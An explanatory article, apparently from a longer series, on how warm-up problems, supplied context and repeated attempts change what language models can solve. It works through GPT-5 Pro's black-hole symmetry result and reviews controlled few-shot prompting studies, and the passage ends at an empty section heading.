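# Elicitation by priming: how warm-up problems, supplied context and fresh sessions change what a language model can solve

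## What is priming, and what does it mean to say that a model can solve a problem?

A language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with a chat interface. Priming a model means giving it material earlier in the same conversation that changes its chance of solving a problem without stating the solution. This material may be an easier problem of the same kind or a page of earlier results. The effect can be large. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 failed a research problem about black holes without a warm-up but solved it after one.

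Results like that make it hard to say what a model can do. A capability claim is a claim that a model can or cannot do a given kind of task. Many such claims omit conditions such as what else was in the conversation, how long the model could work, and how many tries it got. Those conditions need to be recorded before anyone can tell whether priming brought out an ability or supplied part of the answer.

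### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the core of a model as a function that takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them. The software adds that token to the list and runs the function again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand draws.

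The list is the model's context, which is all the text it takes as input when it produces its next words, including its own earlier output. In a chatbot, the context includes the user's messages, the replies so far, any files, and usually instructions from the company that the user never sees. The context window is the largest number of tokens the context can hold. A session is one run of the model on one growing context. The model's parameters, the numbers set in training, don't change during a session. So if a model does better on a problem at the tenth message than at the first, the improvement comes from either the text in between or luck.

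Language models appear to pick up new tasks from examples in their context, without retraining. Researchers call this in-context learning, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes it as still raising basic questions about how the models work.

Luck also affects whether a model solves a problem, more than a chatbot user might expect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding models ten times on the same 500 software repairs. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Every token becomes input to the ones after it, so the small differences grew into different strategies. Engineers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software should always take the highest-scoring token, but rounding errors and the way servers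 batch requests still produce differences. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at temperature 0, although nothing had changed that could have affected the result.

Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples, learn in training to write out their working before they give a final answer. The working consists of ordinary tokens and goes into the context, where it serves as scratch paper. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical work on why this helps: a single pass through the model does too little computation for many problems that take several steps in sequence. A model that fails a problem may therefore solve it when allowed more working.

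### The forms of help

Suppose someone wants a model to find every real number x for which x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0. (The answers are 2, −2, 3 and −3. Current models should find this easy, but the algebra is short enough to show which kind of help is which.) The equation is the target problem, the one the capability claim is about. A cold attempt is a fresh session that contains the equation and nothing else. Help can then take several forms:

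- With a warm-up problem, the model first solves y² − 13y + 36 = 0 by itself and then meets the target problem in the same session.
- With a seeded context, someone pastes in notes from earlier work, which show that whenever x is a solution −x is one too, and then poses the equation.
- With a fresh session, the user abandons a long attempt that went wrong and opens a new conversation, carrying over the equation and perhaps one finding worth keeping.
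- With encouragement, the model stops at x = 2 and the user replies "keep going, you can do this", which contains no algebra.

A hint is information about the solution, supplied by someone or something that has it. "Treat x² as the unknown" is a hint, and so is "keep going, there are four solutions". Warm-up problems are harder to separate from hints than they seem, because whoever chose y² − 13y + 36 = 0 as a warm-up had probably noticed that the target is a quadratic in x², and the choice may pass on some of that information.

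Evaluators use the broader term elicitation for any effort to get the best performance a model can reach on a task without teaching it the task. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and its performance when better elicited. Elicitation often includes work on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, helper agents or repeated attempts.

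### Writing the conditions down

The chance that a given model solves problem x is written p(x | c, b), where c is everything in the starting context besides the problem and b is the budget. The budget is whatever limits the work, usually a number of tokens, sometimes tool calls or hours. A cold attempt has an empty context, written ∅, so its chance of success is p(x | ∅, b). If a warm-up w helps, p(x | w, b) is larger than p(x | ∅, b), and the difference is the size of the effect. The budget has to be the same in both cases, since otherwise the extra working time might account for the gain.

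Others have defined similar notation. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines capability on a task as the probability of success given the state of the task's prerequisites. "Natural capability" is the probability with nothing supplied, "intrinsic capability" the probability with the correct prerequisites supplied, and "resilience capability" the probability with false prerequisites supplied instead. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) treats each problem in a benchmark as having its own hidden chance of success, and every run as an independent draw from it. The share of successes over many runs under the same conditions is an estimate of that chance.

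The budget has its own letter because it changes the result considerably on some tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 far more tokens than evaluators typically allow. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the average score by 11.7 percentage points, though the spread was nearly as large as the gain and the test used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. A low score at a small budget may therefore be due to the budget, but evaluators have to check this for each task.

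### One try or many

Say that one attempt succeeds with probability p, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.1, so pass@1 is 10%), its chance of solving it at least once is 41% in five attempts (pass@5) and 65% in ten (pass@10).

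The attempts must be independent, meaning that each is a separate draw on the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out. Ten cold attempts meet this condition, but ten tries in one conversation do not, because each later try has the earlier ones in its context, which changes c. Rewording the question between sessions also changes c, so those attempts are not independent either.

Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used automatic tests to do this for programs written by their model, Codex. One version of Codex produced at least one working program in 100 tries for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead chose the program with the highest average probability under the model, it worked for 44.5%. Codex is long out of date, but a mathematician with a hundred candidate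 proofs and no quick way to check them has the same problem of choosing the right one.

Chen and colleagues also introduced the usual way to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Putting the observed success rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate, so evaluators instead calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. With 2 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The first formula, with p = 0.2, would have given 67%.

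It is also a mistake to treat a benchmark's average score as p, because p is the chance of solving a single problem in one attempt, and it varies widely between problems. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which Codex's chances in one attempt were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Over ten attempts, its chances of solving each at least once rise to nearly 100%, 84% and 5%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports the results of running GPT-5 32 times on 290 FrontierMath problems. A single run solved 29% of the problems, and the 32 runs together solved 46%. If every problem had the same 29% chance of being solved in each run, 32 runs would have solved practically all of them.

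A string of failures also does not show that p is zero. Epoch AI took ten of the problems that GPT-5 had failed to solve in 32 tries and ran each another 100 times, again without success. But a problem that takes ten steps, with even odds of getting each one right, has a p of 1 in 1,024 and would still be unsolved after 132 attempts about 88% of the time. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 50% on the same part of the benchmark, more than GPT-5 had managed in 32 tries.

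Another measure is how often all k attempts succeed. For one of the coding models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a single attempt solved 34.4% of tasks, at least one of five attempts solved 52.9%, and all five solved only 15.5%. Any of these numbers could be taken as the share of tasks the model "can" solve. The newest models are more consistent, at least on some tasks. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's success on yes-or-no tasks barely changed over ten attempts, while two weaker models varied widely. This means that Astra's chance of solving a given task of this kind is usually close to 0 or close to 1. More attempts therefore make little difference, though a different context might still change the result.

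### Three readings of "can"

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction for speakers of a language, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies it to machines. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". A student who passes a test by cheating, an example from Millière and Rathkopf, performs well without the competence. So a single success or failure does not settle whether a system has a capacity, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about language models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) questions whether the distinction carries over to current models, arguing that there is no reason to think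 more time or working memory would change how they handle deeply nested sentences, as it does for people. That may be right about grammar, but McFadyen and colleagues found that more room to work did change the results on hard mathematics.

For a single target problem, the notation allows something more exact. Fix a budget b, and let "usually" mean with a chance of at least one half. Then "the model can solve x" has at least three readings:

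1. The model usually solves x when simply asked: p(x | ∅, b) is at least one half.
2. The model usually solves x under some context: there is a c, of any kind, for which p(x | c, b) is at least one half.
3. The model usually solves x under some context that a person without the answer could have supplied: there is such a c among the contexts that somebody ignorant of the solution could have written.

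A cut-off of one half is arbitrary, but some cut-off is necessary. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that prints tokens at random. It has some chance of printing any correct answer, but nobody would say it has abilities because of that. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two cut-offs. The lower one is near zero, and below it success is practically impossible. The higher one is for problems that a model solves reliably.

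On one definition, a model can solve a problem if it answers correctly in at least one context. This is close to what Harding and Sharadin call the "orthodox" analysis, which also requires reliable success across many problems of a kind. They take it to be the working assumption of most people in machine learning. When a better prompt raises a score, researchers say the prompt brought out an ability that was already there, which fits this analysis. But a context may contain anything, including the answer. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding. Harding and Sharadin prefer another account, on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

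If we count only contexts that a person without the answer could have supplied, we exclude the instruction to say 57. Whether a model can solve a problem then also depends on what such a person would have thought of. They could always simply ask the model to solve it, so a model that usually succeeds when simply asked can solve the problem on all three readings.

Suppose a model solves the equation in x⁴ 10% of the time when simply asked and 80% of the time after the warm-up in y. It cannot solve the equation if "can" means when simply asked, but it can if any context is allowed. If the context has to come from a person without the answer, whether the model can solve it depends on whether someone who did not know how to solve the equation would have thought of that warm-up. One could test this by letting such people choose the warm-ups.

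## What happened when GPT-5 was given a warm-up problem?

In June 2025, Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, published new symmetries of an equation that describes black holes. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, he gave the equation to GPT-5 Pro, a version of the model that works longer on each answer, to see whether it could find the same symmetries.

GPT-5 failed to solve the original problem at first. In a new session, it solved a simpler version and then the original. The simpler version is the same equation written in other coordinates, so this is a good case for asking how much of an answer a warm-up problem can contain.

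### The target problem

The equation describes a wave around a rotating black hole. The wave does not change over time and looks the same from every side of the axis of rotation, so its strength ψ depends on only two coordinates: r, a measure of distance from the centre, and x, the cosine of the angle from the axis. M stands for the black hole's mass and a for its spin. The equation is

∂/∂r [Δ ∂ψ/∂r] + ∂/∂x [(1 − x²) ∂ψ/∂x] = 0, with Δ = r² − 2Mr + a²

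where ∂/∂r means the rate of change as r varies and x stays fixed. Its solutions describe how a black hole responds when something nearby pulls on it, as the Moon pulls on the oceans. Physicists express the strength of such a response in Love numbers, which they named after the mathematician Augustus Love. For black holes these numbers are zero, and many physicists suspect that a symmetry is the reason.

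*The natural extension to PDEs of Lie’s reduction of order algorithm* (2024) defines a symmetry of a differential equation as a transformation that turns any solution into another solution. For the equation describing the same kind of wave in empty space, sliding a solution one metre up the axis gives another solution, because empty space is the same everywhere along the axis. Lupsasca was looking for nontrivial symmetries. Doubling ψ also gives a new solution, but this symmetry is trivial because every linear equation with zero on the right-hand side has it.

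Specifically, he asked for the Lie point symmetries. These are transformations of the coordinates and of ψ that can be built up from very small steps, and a generator is the formula for one small step. The standard way to find the generators, which comes from the nineteenth-century mathematician Sophus Lie, is to write down a general generator with unknown functions, require that the transformation leave the equation unchanged, and solve for the functions. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lie symmetry analysis* describes software packages that carry out the whole procedure.

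The black-hole equation was hard even with software. In *Why there is no Love in black holes* (2025), Lupsasca calls his calculation "very tedious" and says he had to replace r with another coordinate to make it manageable. The calculation gave him three nontrivial symmetries, which explain why the Love numbers are zero when the tide is symmetric around the axis.

### The three runs

Lupsasca's account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* gives the time the model spent on each question:

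| Session | Question | Time | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Black-hole equation | 5 min 13 s | Wrong: no nontrivial symmetries exist |
| Second | Flat-space equation | 10 min 27 s | Correct |
| Second, continued | Black-hole equation | 18 min 9 s | Correct |

Each time, Lupsasca asked the model only what the Lie point symmetries of the equation were, without telling it that there were any.

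The idea of a warm-up came from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as Lupsasca recounts in *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* (2025), an episode of OpenAI's podcast. Chen had challenged Lupsasca to try a hard problem on the model. When the model failed, Chen told him to give it an easier question. Lupsasca chose the same equation with the black hole removed, which physicists call the flat-space limit. After the model solved that, Chen suggested trying the hard problem again in the same chat, now that the model had been "primed".

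With the black hole gone, M and a are both zero. Lupsasca wrote the equation in cylindrical coordinates, where ρ is the distance from the axis and z is the height along it:

∂²ψ/∂ρ² + (1/ρ) ∂ψ/∂ρ + ∂²ψ/∂z² = 0

GPT-5 Pro found its three nontrivial generators:

- H₊ = ∂/∂z, which slides a solution along the axis.
- H₀ = ρ ∂/∂ρ + z ∂/∂z + ½, which stretches or shrinks it.
- H₋ = 2ρz ∂/∂ρ − (ρ² − z²) ∂/∂z + z, which turns space inside out through a sphere, slides it along the axis, and turns it back.

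None of this was new mathematics. Lupsasca says people have studied the equation for 200 years, so its symmetries were probably in the training data. The warm-up was still not easy for the models of the time. In a later podcast interview, transcribed in StationLM's *Doing Vibe Physics* (2026), he recalls that he also tried it on models from OpenAI's competitors and none of them solved it.

The answers to the black-hole question look much worse. The stretching generator, for instance, is

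H₀ = [(r − M)Δ ∂/∂r + (M² − a²)x(1 − x²) ∂/∂x] / [(r − M)² − (M² − a²)x²] + ½

All three of the model's generators matched those in Lupsasca's paper. He says the model's training data ended before the paper came out, but a web search could still have found it. Lupsasca states that GPT-5 Pro had no access to his paper, but he does not describe checking whether it had searched the web. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who wrote up another experiment in the same collection, did check for this by inspecting the model's reasoning.

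He concluded that the warm-up mattered, perhaps because a simpler equation with the same symmetries can prime "retrieval or internal pattern activation". If so, the model already had what it needed, and the easy equation brought it into use. He also concluded that the generators were too structured to be a lucky guess. He thought the model had probably recognised the symmetry of the flat equation and looked for a curved counterpart, or had found a change of coordinates that simplifies the black-hole equation toward the flat one, or had done some of both.

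### The same equation in other coordinates

A suitable change of coordinates does more than simplify the black-hole equation. In empty space, the two sets of coordinates are related by ρ² = r²(1 − x²) and z = rx. Lupsasca gives a slightly different rule for the black hole:

ρ² = Δ(1 − x²) and z = (r − M)x

In these coordinates, the black-hole equation becomes exactly the flat-space equation for any mass and spin. The left side of the black-hole equation equals the left side of the flat-space equation multiplied by (r − M)² − (M² − a²)x². This factor is positive everywhere outside the black hole's horizon, so the two equations have the same solutions there. Lupsasca describes this as removing the black hole by a change of coordinates. It also gives an intuitive reason why the Love numbers are zero, since empty space contains nothing for a tide to deform.

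One example illustrates the rule. In flat space, ψ = z is a solution because it does not depend on ρ and its second derivative in z is zero. If the rule is right, ψ = (r − M)x must solve the black-hole equation. The first term of that equation is the derivative of Δx with respect to r, which is 2(r − M)x. The second is the derivative of (1 − x²)(r − M) with respect to x, which is −2(r − M)x, so the two terms add up to zero.

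The symmetries carry over in the same way, and one can check this on H₀. Leave out the constant ½. What remains is a first-order operator, and its effect on the two coordinates determines it completely. The flat version, ρ ∂/∂ρ + z ∂/∂z, sends z to z and ρ² to 2ρ². To see what the black-hole version does, write u for r − M and D for M² − a². Then Δ = u² − D, and the long formula shrinks to

[uΔ ∂/∂r + Dx(1 − x²) ∂/∂x] / (u² − Dx²)

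The numerator applied to z = ux gives uxΔ + uxD(1 − x²) = ux(u² − Dx²). Dividing by u² − Dx² leaves ux, which is z. The numerator applied to ρ² = Δ(1 − x²) gives 2u²Δ(1 − x²) − 2Dx²Δ(1 − x²) = 2ρ²(u² − Dx²), and dividing by the same factor leaves 2ρ². The complicated generator is therefore the ordinary stretching of flat space, written in r and x. The other two generators also match their flat versions.

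A substitution turns the warm-up into the target, just as y = x² turns y² − 13y + 36 = 0 into x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0. When GPT-5 Pro returned to the black hole problem, its context held the target in simpler coordinates and the full answer in those coordinates, which it had worked out itself. But it had not been told that the two equations were equivalent. It still had to find the substitution, or some other route, and correctly rewrite three generators in terms of r and x.

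### Could it have been luck?

Suppose the warm-up did nothing, and GPT-5 Pro had the same chance p of solving the black-hole problem on both attempts. The probability that it fails and then succeeds is

(1 − p) × p

This probability is 9% if p is 0.1, 21% if p is 0.3, and 25%, its maximum, if p is 0.5. If a hundred physicists had each tried this with a problem their model solves half the time, about 25 would have seen what Lupsasca saw, even if the warm-up had no effect.

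The figure is worse for anyone who, like Lupsasca, tries a warm-up only after a failure. Once the first attempt has failed, the chance that the second succeeds is p. If p is one half, half of all useless warm-ups would appear to work. Those warm-ups are also more likely to end up in a collection of GPT-5's achievements.

The two attempts are limited evidence for priming. If priming had the strongest possible effect, raising the chance of success from 0 to 1, a cold failure followed by a primed success would occur every time. If priming had no effect and GPT-5 Pro solved the problem half the time, the same sequence would occur a quarter of the time, so the evidence favours priming by at most four to one. If the model solved it only 5% of the time, the ratio could be as high as 21 to one. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often GPT-5 Pro would have solved the problem cold,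 which is hard to estimate from a single cold attempt. Lupsasca wrote on X that the model "needs priming on the flat-space case", but one failure can't establish that. Even three failures would not be enough. Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI's science team, remarks in *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* that people tend to give up after about three tries, even on problems that the model can sometimes solve.

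Lupsasca's argument that the generators are too structured for a lucky guess rules out guessing at coefficients, but luck can also decide which method a model tries. One run might begin Lie's procedure, make an algebra mistake and conclude that no symmetries exist, while another happens to try a change of coordinates. Bjarnason and colleagues saw coding models diverge like this within the first few percent of a run.

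### More time and a new session

The comparison also did not control for time. The model spent 18 minutes on the black-hole problem after the warm-up, compared with 5 minutes before it. Including the warm-up, the successful session took 28 minutes and 36 seconds.

The extra time is hard to interpret because GPT-5 Pro controls how long it runs. The warm-up may have led it to a slower method that works, or the second run may have lasted longer by chance, in which case a cold attempt of 18 minutes might also have succeeded. Bubeck's experiment shows that time can sometimes make up for missing context. He gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of an optimisation paper, and the model improved its main theorem about halfway to the best possible result. OpenAI's internal models, which can work for hours, reached the best possible result when given only the question.

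The successful attempt also took place in a new session, so the earlier wrong answer was not in its context. The failed attempt had no earlier conversation in its context either, which makes the new session less important. The natural comparison is still with a second attempt without the warm-up, in another new session, but Lupsasca does not report one.

The warm-up may also have given the model a largely non-mathematical hint that the second equation had interesting symmetries. Most equations of this kind have none, and Lupsasca says he deliberately avoided a leading question. But after the warm-up, the context contained an equation with three interesting symmetries, followed by the same question about a related equation. A student in an exam would take that as a sign that "none" was the wrong answer. If the model made the same inference, it would have had a reason to keep looking. This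 would be a real effect of the warm-up, but a different one from retrieval.

### Reasons to think the warm-up helped

The algebra is better evidence for a priming effect than the two attempts are. Someone who starts cold has to either run Lie's procedure on an equation with awkward coefficients, which took Lupsasca days, or think of the flat-space equation unprompted. Starting from the flat-space answer, they only need to find a substitution and convert three formulas, which is much shorter and can be checked step by step. It would be surprising if a model that can do this kind of algebra didn't benefit from starting with that answer.

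The substitution was also partly known already. For a black hole that does not rotate, physicists have long known coordinates that turn the equation into the flat one. *Love numbers of black holes and compact objects*, a review from 2026, presents them as the standard Weyl coordinates. When the spin a is zero, Lupsasca's rule gives exactly these coordinates, and adding spin changes only Δ. GPT-5 Pro's training data very likely included the version without rotation. Textbooks usually show the equation in ρ and z beside it, so seeing that equation may have enabled the model to recall the rule. This would fit what Lupsasca said about retrieval. It would also mean that the warm-up worked by supplying a specific piece of information, the form that the target equation takes after the right change of coordinates.

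Lupsasca already knew the answer when he chose the warm-up. His paper contains the flat-space equation, its generators and the rule that connects them to the black hole, so he knew how useful the warm-up could be. But he says it was "the obvious warmup that you would do as a human", and that he started with flat space himself when he was working on the problem and did not yet have the answer. This is good evidence that a physicist without the solution would have picked the same warm-up. If GPT-5 Pro's success after the warm-up was typical, it probably could solve the problem under the last of the three readings of "can", which allows only help that a person without the answer could have given.

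Still, the flat-space equation may have helped the model more than it helped Lupsasca. He found the generators by working directly on the black-hole equation, and he presents the change of coordinates as a simpler approach he saw in retrospect. Another physicist, Penna, had noticed the importance of the same rule at about the same time, by a different method. Lupsasca also gave the model a little help by posing the warm-up in ρ and z, where the symmetries are easiest to see. Setting M and a to zero in the target gives the flat-space equation in r and x. Physicists routinely change from those coordinates to ρ and z, but the model did not have to.

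### Retellings and reruns

Retellings tended to leave out the conditions under which GPT-5 Pro solved the problem. OpenAI Academy's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026) reports that it found the symmetries in about 18 minutes "with minimal guidance", and mentions neither the failed attempt nor the warm-up. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* gives a time of less than 30 minutes, also omits the warm-up, and names the model as GPT-5.2 Pro, which did not exist in August 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI builds 'AI for Science' team to advance computational discovery* uses the phrase "minimal setup". The podcast's own page, Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, does describe the warm-up but says the model needed eleven minutes, apparently confusing this problem with one that an earlier model had solved for Lupsasca. Readers of the first two accounts would naturally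 think that the model had solved the problem without a warm-up.

Nobody seems to have published a proper rerun, though one would have taken little effort. The closest to one is an anecdote in a Russian news story, Newsinfo's *GPT-5 заглянул внутрь чёрной дыры — и нашёл симметрию быстрее, чем человек*. A user of X gave the problem to what the user believed was Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, then still in testing, and said that it finished in two minutes. It is unclear whether the user included the warm-up, so the anecdote provides little evidence about priming.

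Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* describes GPT‑5.2's contributions to research as more consistent than those in the GPT-5 case studies, and in early 2026 Lupsasca and four colleagues used it to find a new formula in particle physics. A current model would probably solve the black-hole problem without a warm-up, but that would not tell us whether GPT-5 Pro needed one. A newer model may have learned the answer from Lupsasca's and Penna's papers, which have been public since mid-2025. Finding out would require running GPT-5 Pro itself, with web search off, many times with the warm-up and many times without.

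## Do related problems help in controlled tests, and why would they?

Lupsasca compared a single attempt without a warm-up to a single attempt with one. A controlled test gives the same model hundreds of problems, varies only what comes before them, and compares the scores. Researchers have run many such tests, but mostly with solved examples in the prompt, and rarely with an easier problem that the model first solves by itself. Related examples tended to help older and weaker models but did little for stronger ones, and several reasoning models scored lower with them.

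### Examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question, while zero-shot prompting gives none. Few-shot prompting became popular in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, which did much better on many tasks after a handful of examples. The obvious explanation was that the model learned from the examples how to get from a question to its answer.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation on six models, including GPT-3. It used up to 26 sets of questions that each had a few possible answers, such as whether a review is positive or negative. Each prompt normally contained 16 examples. Replacing the correct answers in these examples with random ones from the list lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes usually had a larger effect. Swapping the example questions for unrelated sentences lowered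 scores by 3 to 16 points for most of the models tested. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

Mathematics problems have no short list of possible answers, so examples might work differently there. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models write their own examples. The prompt asked the model to recall a few relevant problems, solve them, and then solve the target problem, all in one reply. This is close to a warm-up, except that the model chooses the easier problems. The instruction was the same for every problem of a given type, so it could not contain hints about a particular solution. Any gain therefore came from help that someone who didn't know the answer could have given.

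The gains were small in mathematics. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, GPT-3.5 scored 33.9% when told only to think step by step and 37.3% when it wrote its own examples. On the easier word problems of GSM8K, its score rose from 75.8% to 77.8%. It improved more on some other tasks, such as puzzles about the timing of events, where its score rose from 44.8% to 57.6%. The weakest model tested, which solved 2% of GSM8K, gained nothing, presumably because it could not write useful examples.

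Writing and solving extra problems also takes extra tokens, so relevance might have had nothing to do with these gains. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, checked this by asking for irrelevant examples as well. The averages below come from GPT-3.5 on three samples of 500 problems from each mathematics set, and on five tasks in logic and language:

| Examples the model wrote | GSM8K | MATH | Logic and language |
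|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant problems | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| Random problems of the same type | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
| Biology questions | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% |

The model did better on mathematics problems after explaining photosynthesis than after solving related problems, probably because the related problems were harder and it got more of them wrong. Qin and colleagues checked 50 examples of each kind by hand and found that 62% of the related ones were correct, compared with 86% of the random ones. They concluded that performance depends on the accuracy of the examples, not their relevance.

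One of Qin and colleagues' own comparisons casts doubt on the second half of that conclusion. When they replaced the answers in the examples with mostly correct ones from GPT-4, the model scored 44.4% on MATH with relevant examples and 40.0% with random ones. Relevance may help on hard problems once the examples are right, although a gap of four points could be chance if this comparison used a single sample of 500. On GSM8K there was practically no gap. They also did not test the model without examples. Yasunaga and colleagues had measured 75.8% on GSM8K in that condition, about the same as with the irrelevant examples, so the irrelevant examples may have had no effect while the faulty relevant ones lowered the score.

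### Stronger models gain less, and some lose

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and examples appear to have become less useful as models improved. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets. Older models such as Llama 2 7B did much better with eight worked examples. For newer models such as the Qwen2.5 series, examples usually made no difference or lowered the score slightly, even when they were chosen by methods that earlier studies had recommended.

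Cheng and colleagues also found that part of the apparent benefit of examples on GSM8K came from a scoring error. Common testing software took the last number in a reply as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a box, as instructed, and the software misread it. Examples showed the models a format that the software could read. After they corrected the scoring, the models did best with no examples. Any study that finds a benefit from examples has to rule out this explanation.

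The first prominent warning against few-shot prompting for reasoning models came from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper introducing one such model. It states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommends describing the problem directly. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked whether better examples would fix this. For each target problem, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put these in the prompt, with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They tested five models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

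All five models got worse on both tests. One example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% on AIME and 1–5% on GPQA, and three examples lowered it further, by up to 35% on AIME. Some of these models had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style can't have caused the drop. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, which makes the exact figures unreliable, but chance is unlikely to have made every model worse on both tests.

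A later version of the full DeepSeek-R1 also did worse with examples in *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning under altered rules. It answered every question correctly without examples and between 88% and 98% correctly with them, depending on the rules.

There are exceptions. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. The examples probably helped because they showed where other people draw the line between three stars and four, which the model can't work out by reasoning. The rules of algebra are the same in every prompt, so examples don't add this kind of information. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), examples raised Claude 3 Haiku's score by 25 points and GPT-4o's by 16, but lowered Claude 3 Opus's by 7. These examples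 may similarly have clarified what counts as a correct inference.

General advice can go wrong in the same way as examples. Cázares (2026), in *Less Is More*, wrote more than 40 cheat sheets for a competition where models decide whether one algebraic equation implies another. The sheets contained rules and lists of counterexamples, but no worked problems. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b got 59.75% of 400 problems right without a sheet and 79.25% with the best one. On the competition's official test, the same sheet scored 55.5%, slightly below the 56.3% for no sheet, but the paper gives the size of that test as 20 problems, which is too few to separate the two scores. In a trial on 50 problems, the longest sheet did worse than no sheet. Another contestant's sheet scored 99% on one set of problems and only 56.3% on another, so it probably contained information that applied only to the first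 set.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Those models already solve nearly every problem in benchmarks like GSM8K, so examples could not help them much there. The interesting cases for priming are problems a model solves only occasionally, and controlled tests on those are missing.

### What a warm-up might be doing

A warm-up could raise a model's chance of success in at least four ways. It could make clear what kind of task this is and what form the answer should take. It could bring up a method that the model knows but would not have tried. It could produce a result that the model then uses in the target problem. Or the model could simply end up doing more work. Changing the warm-up would help to tell these apart:

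| If the warm-up helps by… | With a wrong final answer in the warm-up | With a warm-up that uses the same method in another subject | With no warm-up but the same total working |
|---|---|---|---|
| showing the kind of task | Still helps | Helps little | Falls short |
| bringing up a method | Still helps, if the method is visible | Helps | Falls short |
| producing a reusable result | Does harm | Helps little | Falls short |
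| causing more work | Still helps | Helps | Does as well |

The first explanation has the best evidence. Min and colleagues found that random answers did little harm, and Cheng and colleagues replaced half the words in their examples with "XXX" with little loss, especially in the largest model.

There is some evidence that examples can lead a model to a useful method. Wang and colleagues had models compare an example with the target problem, write down which techniques should carry over, and then solve the target with the example removed from the context. For three small models, accuracy on AIME rose from 42% to 48%, from 50% to 54% and from 36% to 41%. For GPT-4.1, a larger, non-reasoning model, it rose from 34% to 48%.

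But part of this gain came from the extra work. The procedure uses the target problem three times, so Wang and colleagues compared it with a majority vote among three independent attempts. Voting alone raised the three small models' scores to about 47%, 51% and 39%, which gave between a third and four fifths of the improvement without any example. On AIME, a vote among 32 attempts also beat a longer version of the procedure, in which the model repeatedly revises its solution, for all three models. They report no such comparison for GPT-4.1, so its 14-point gain could also be partly due to extra work.

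The examples in these experiments at best shared a method with the target problem, and their answers were no use in solving it. In the black-hole experiment, by contrast, the warm-up's answer was the target's answer in other coordinates. The disappointing results with examples are therefore weak evidence against warm-ups whose answers can be reused. A proper test would use pairs of problems where the first answer is used to solve the second, and would include a condition with a corrupted first answer.

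### Priming as a choice between methods

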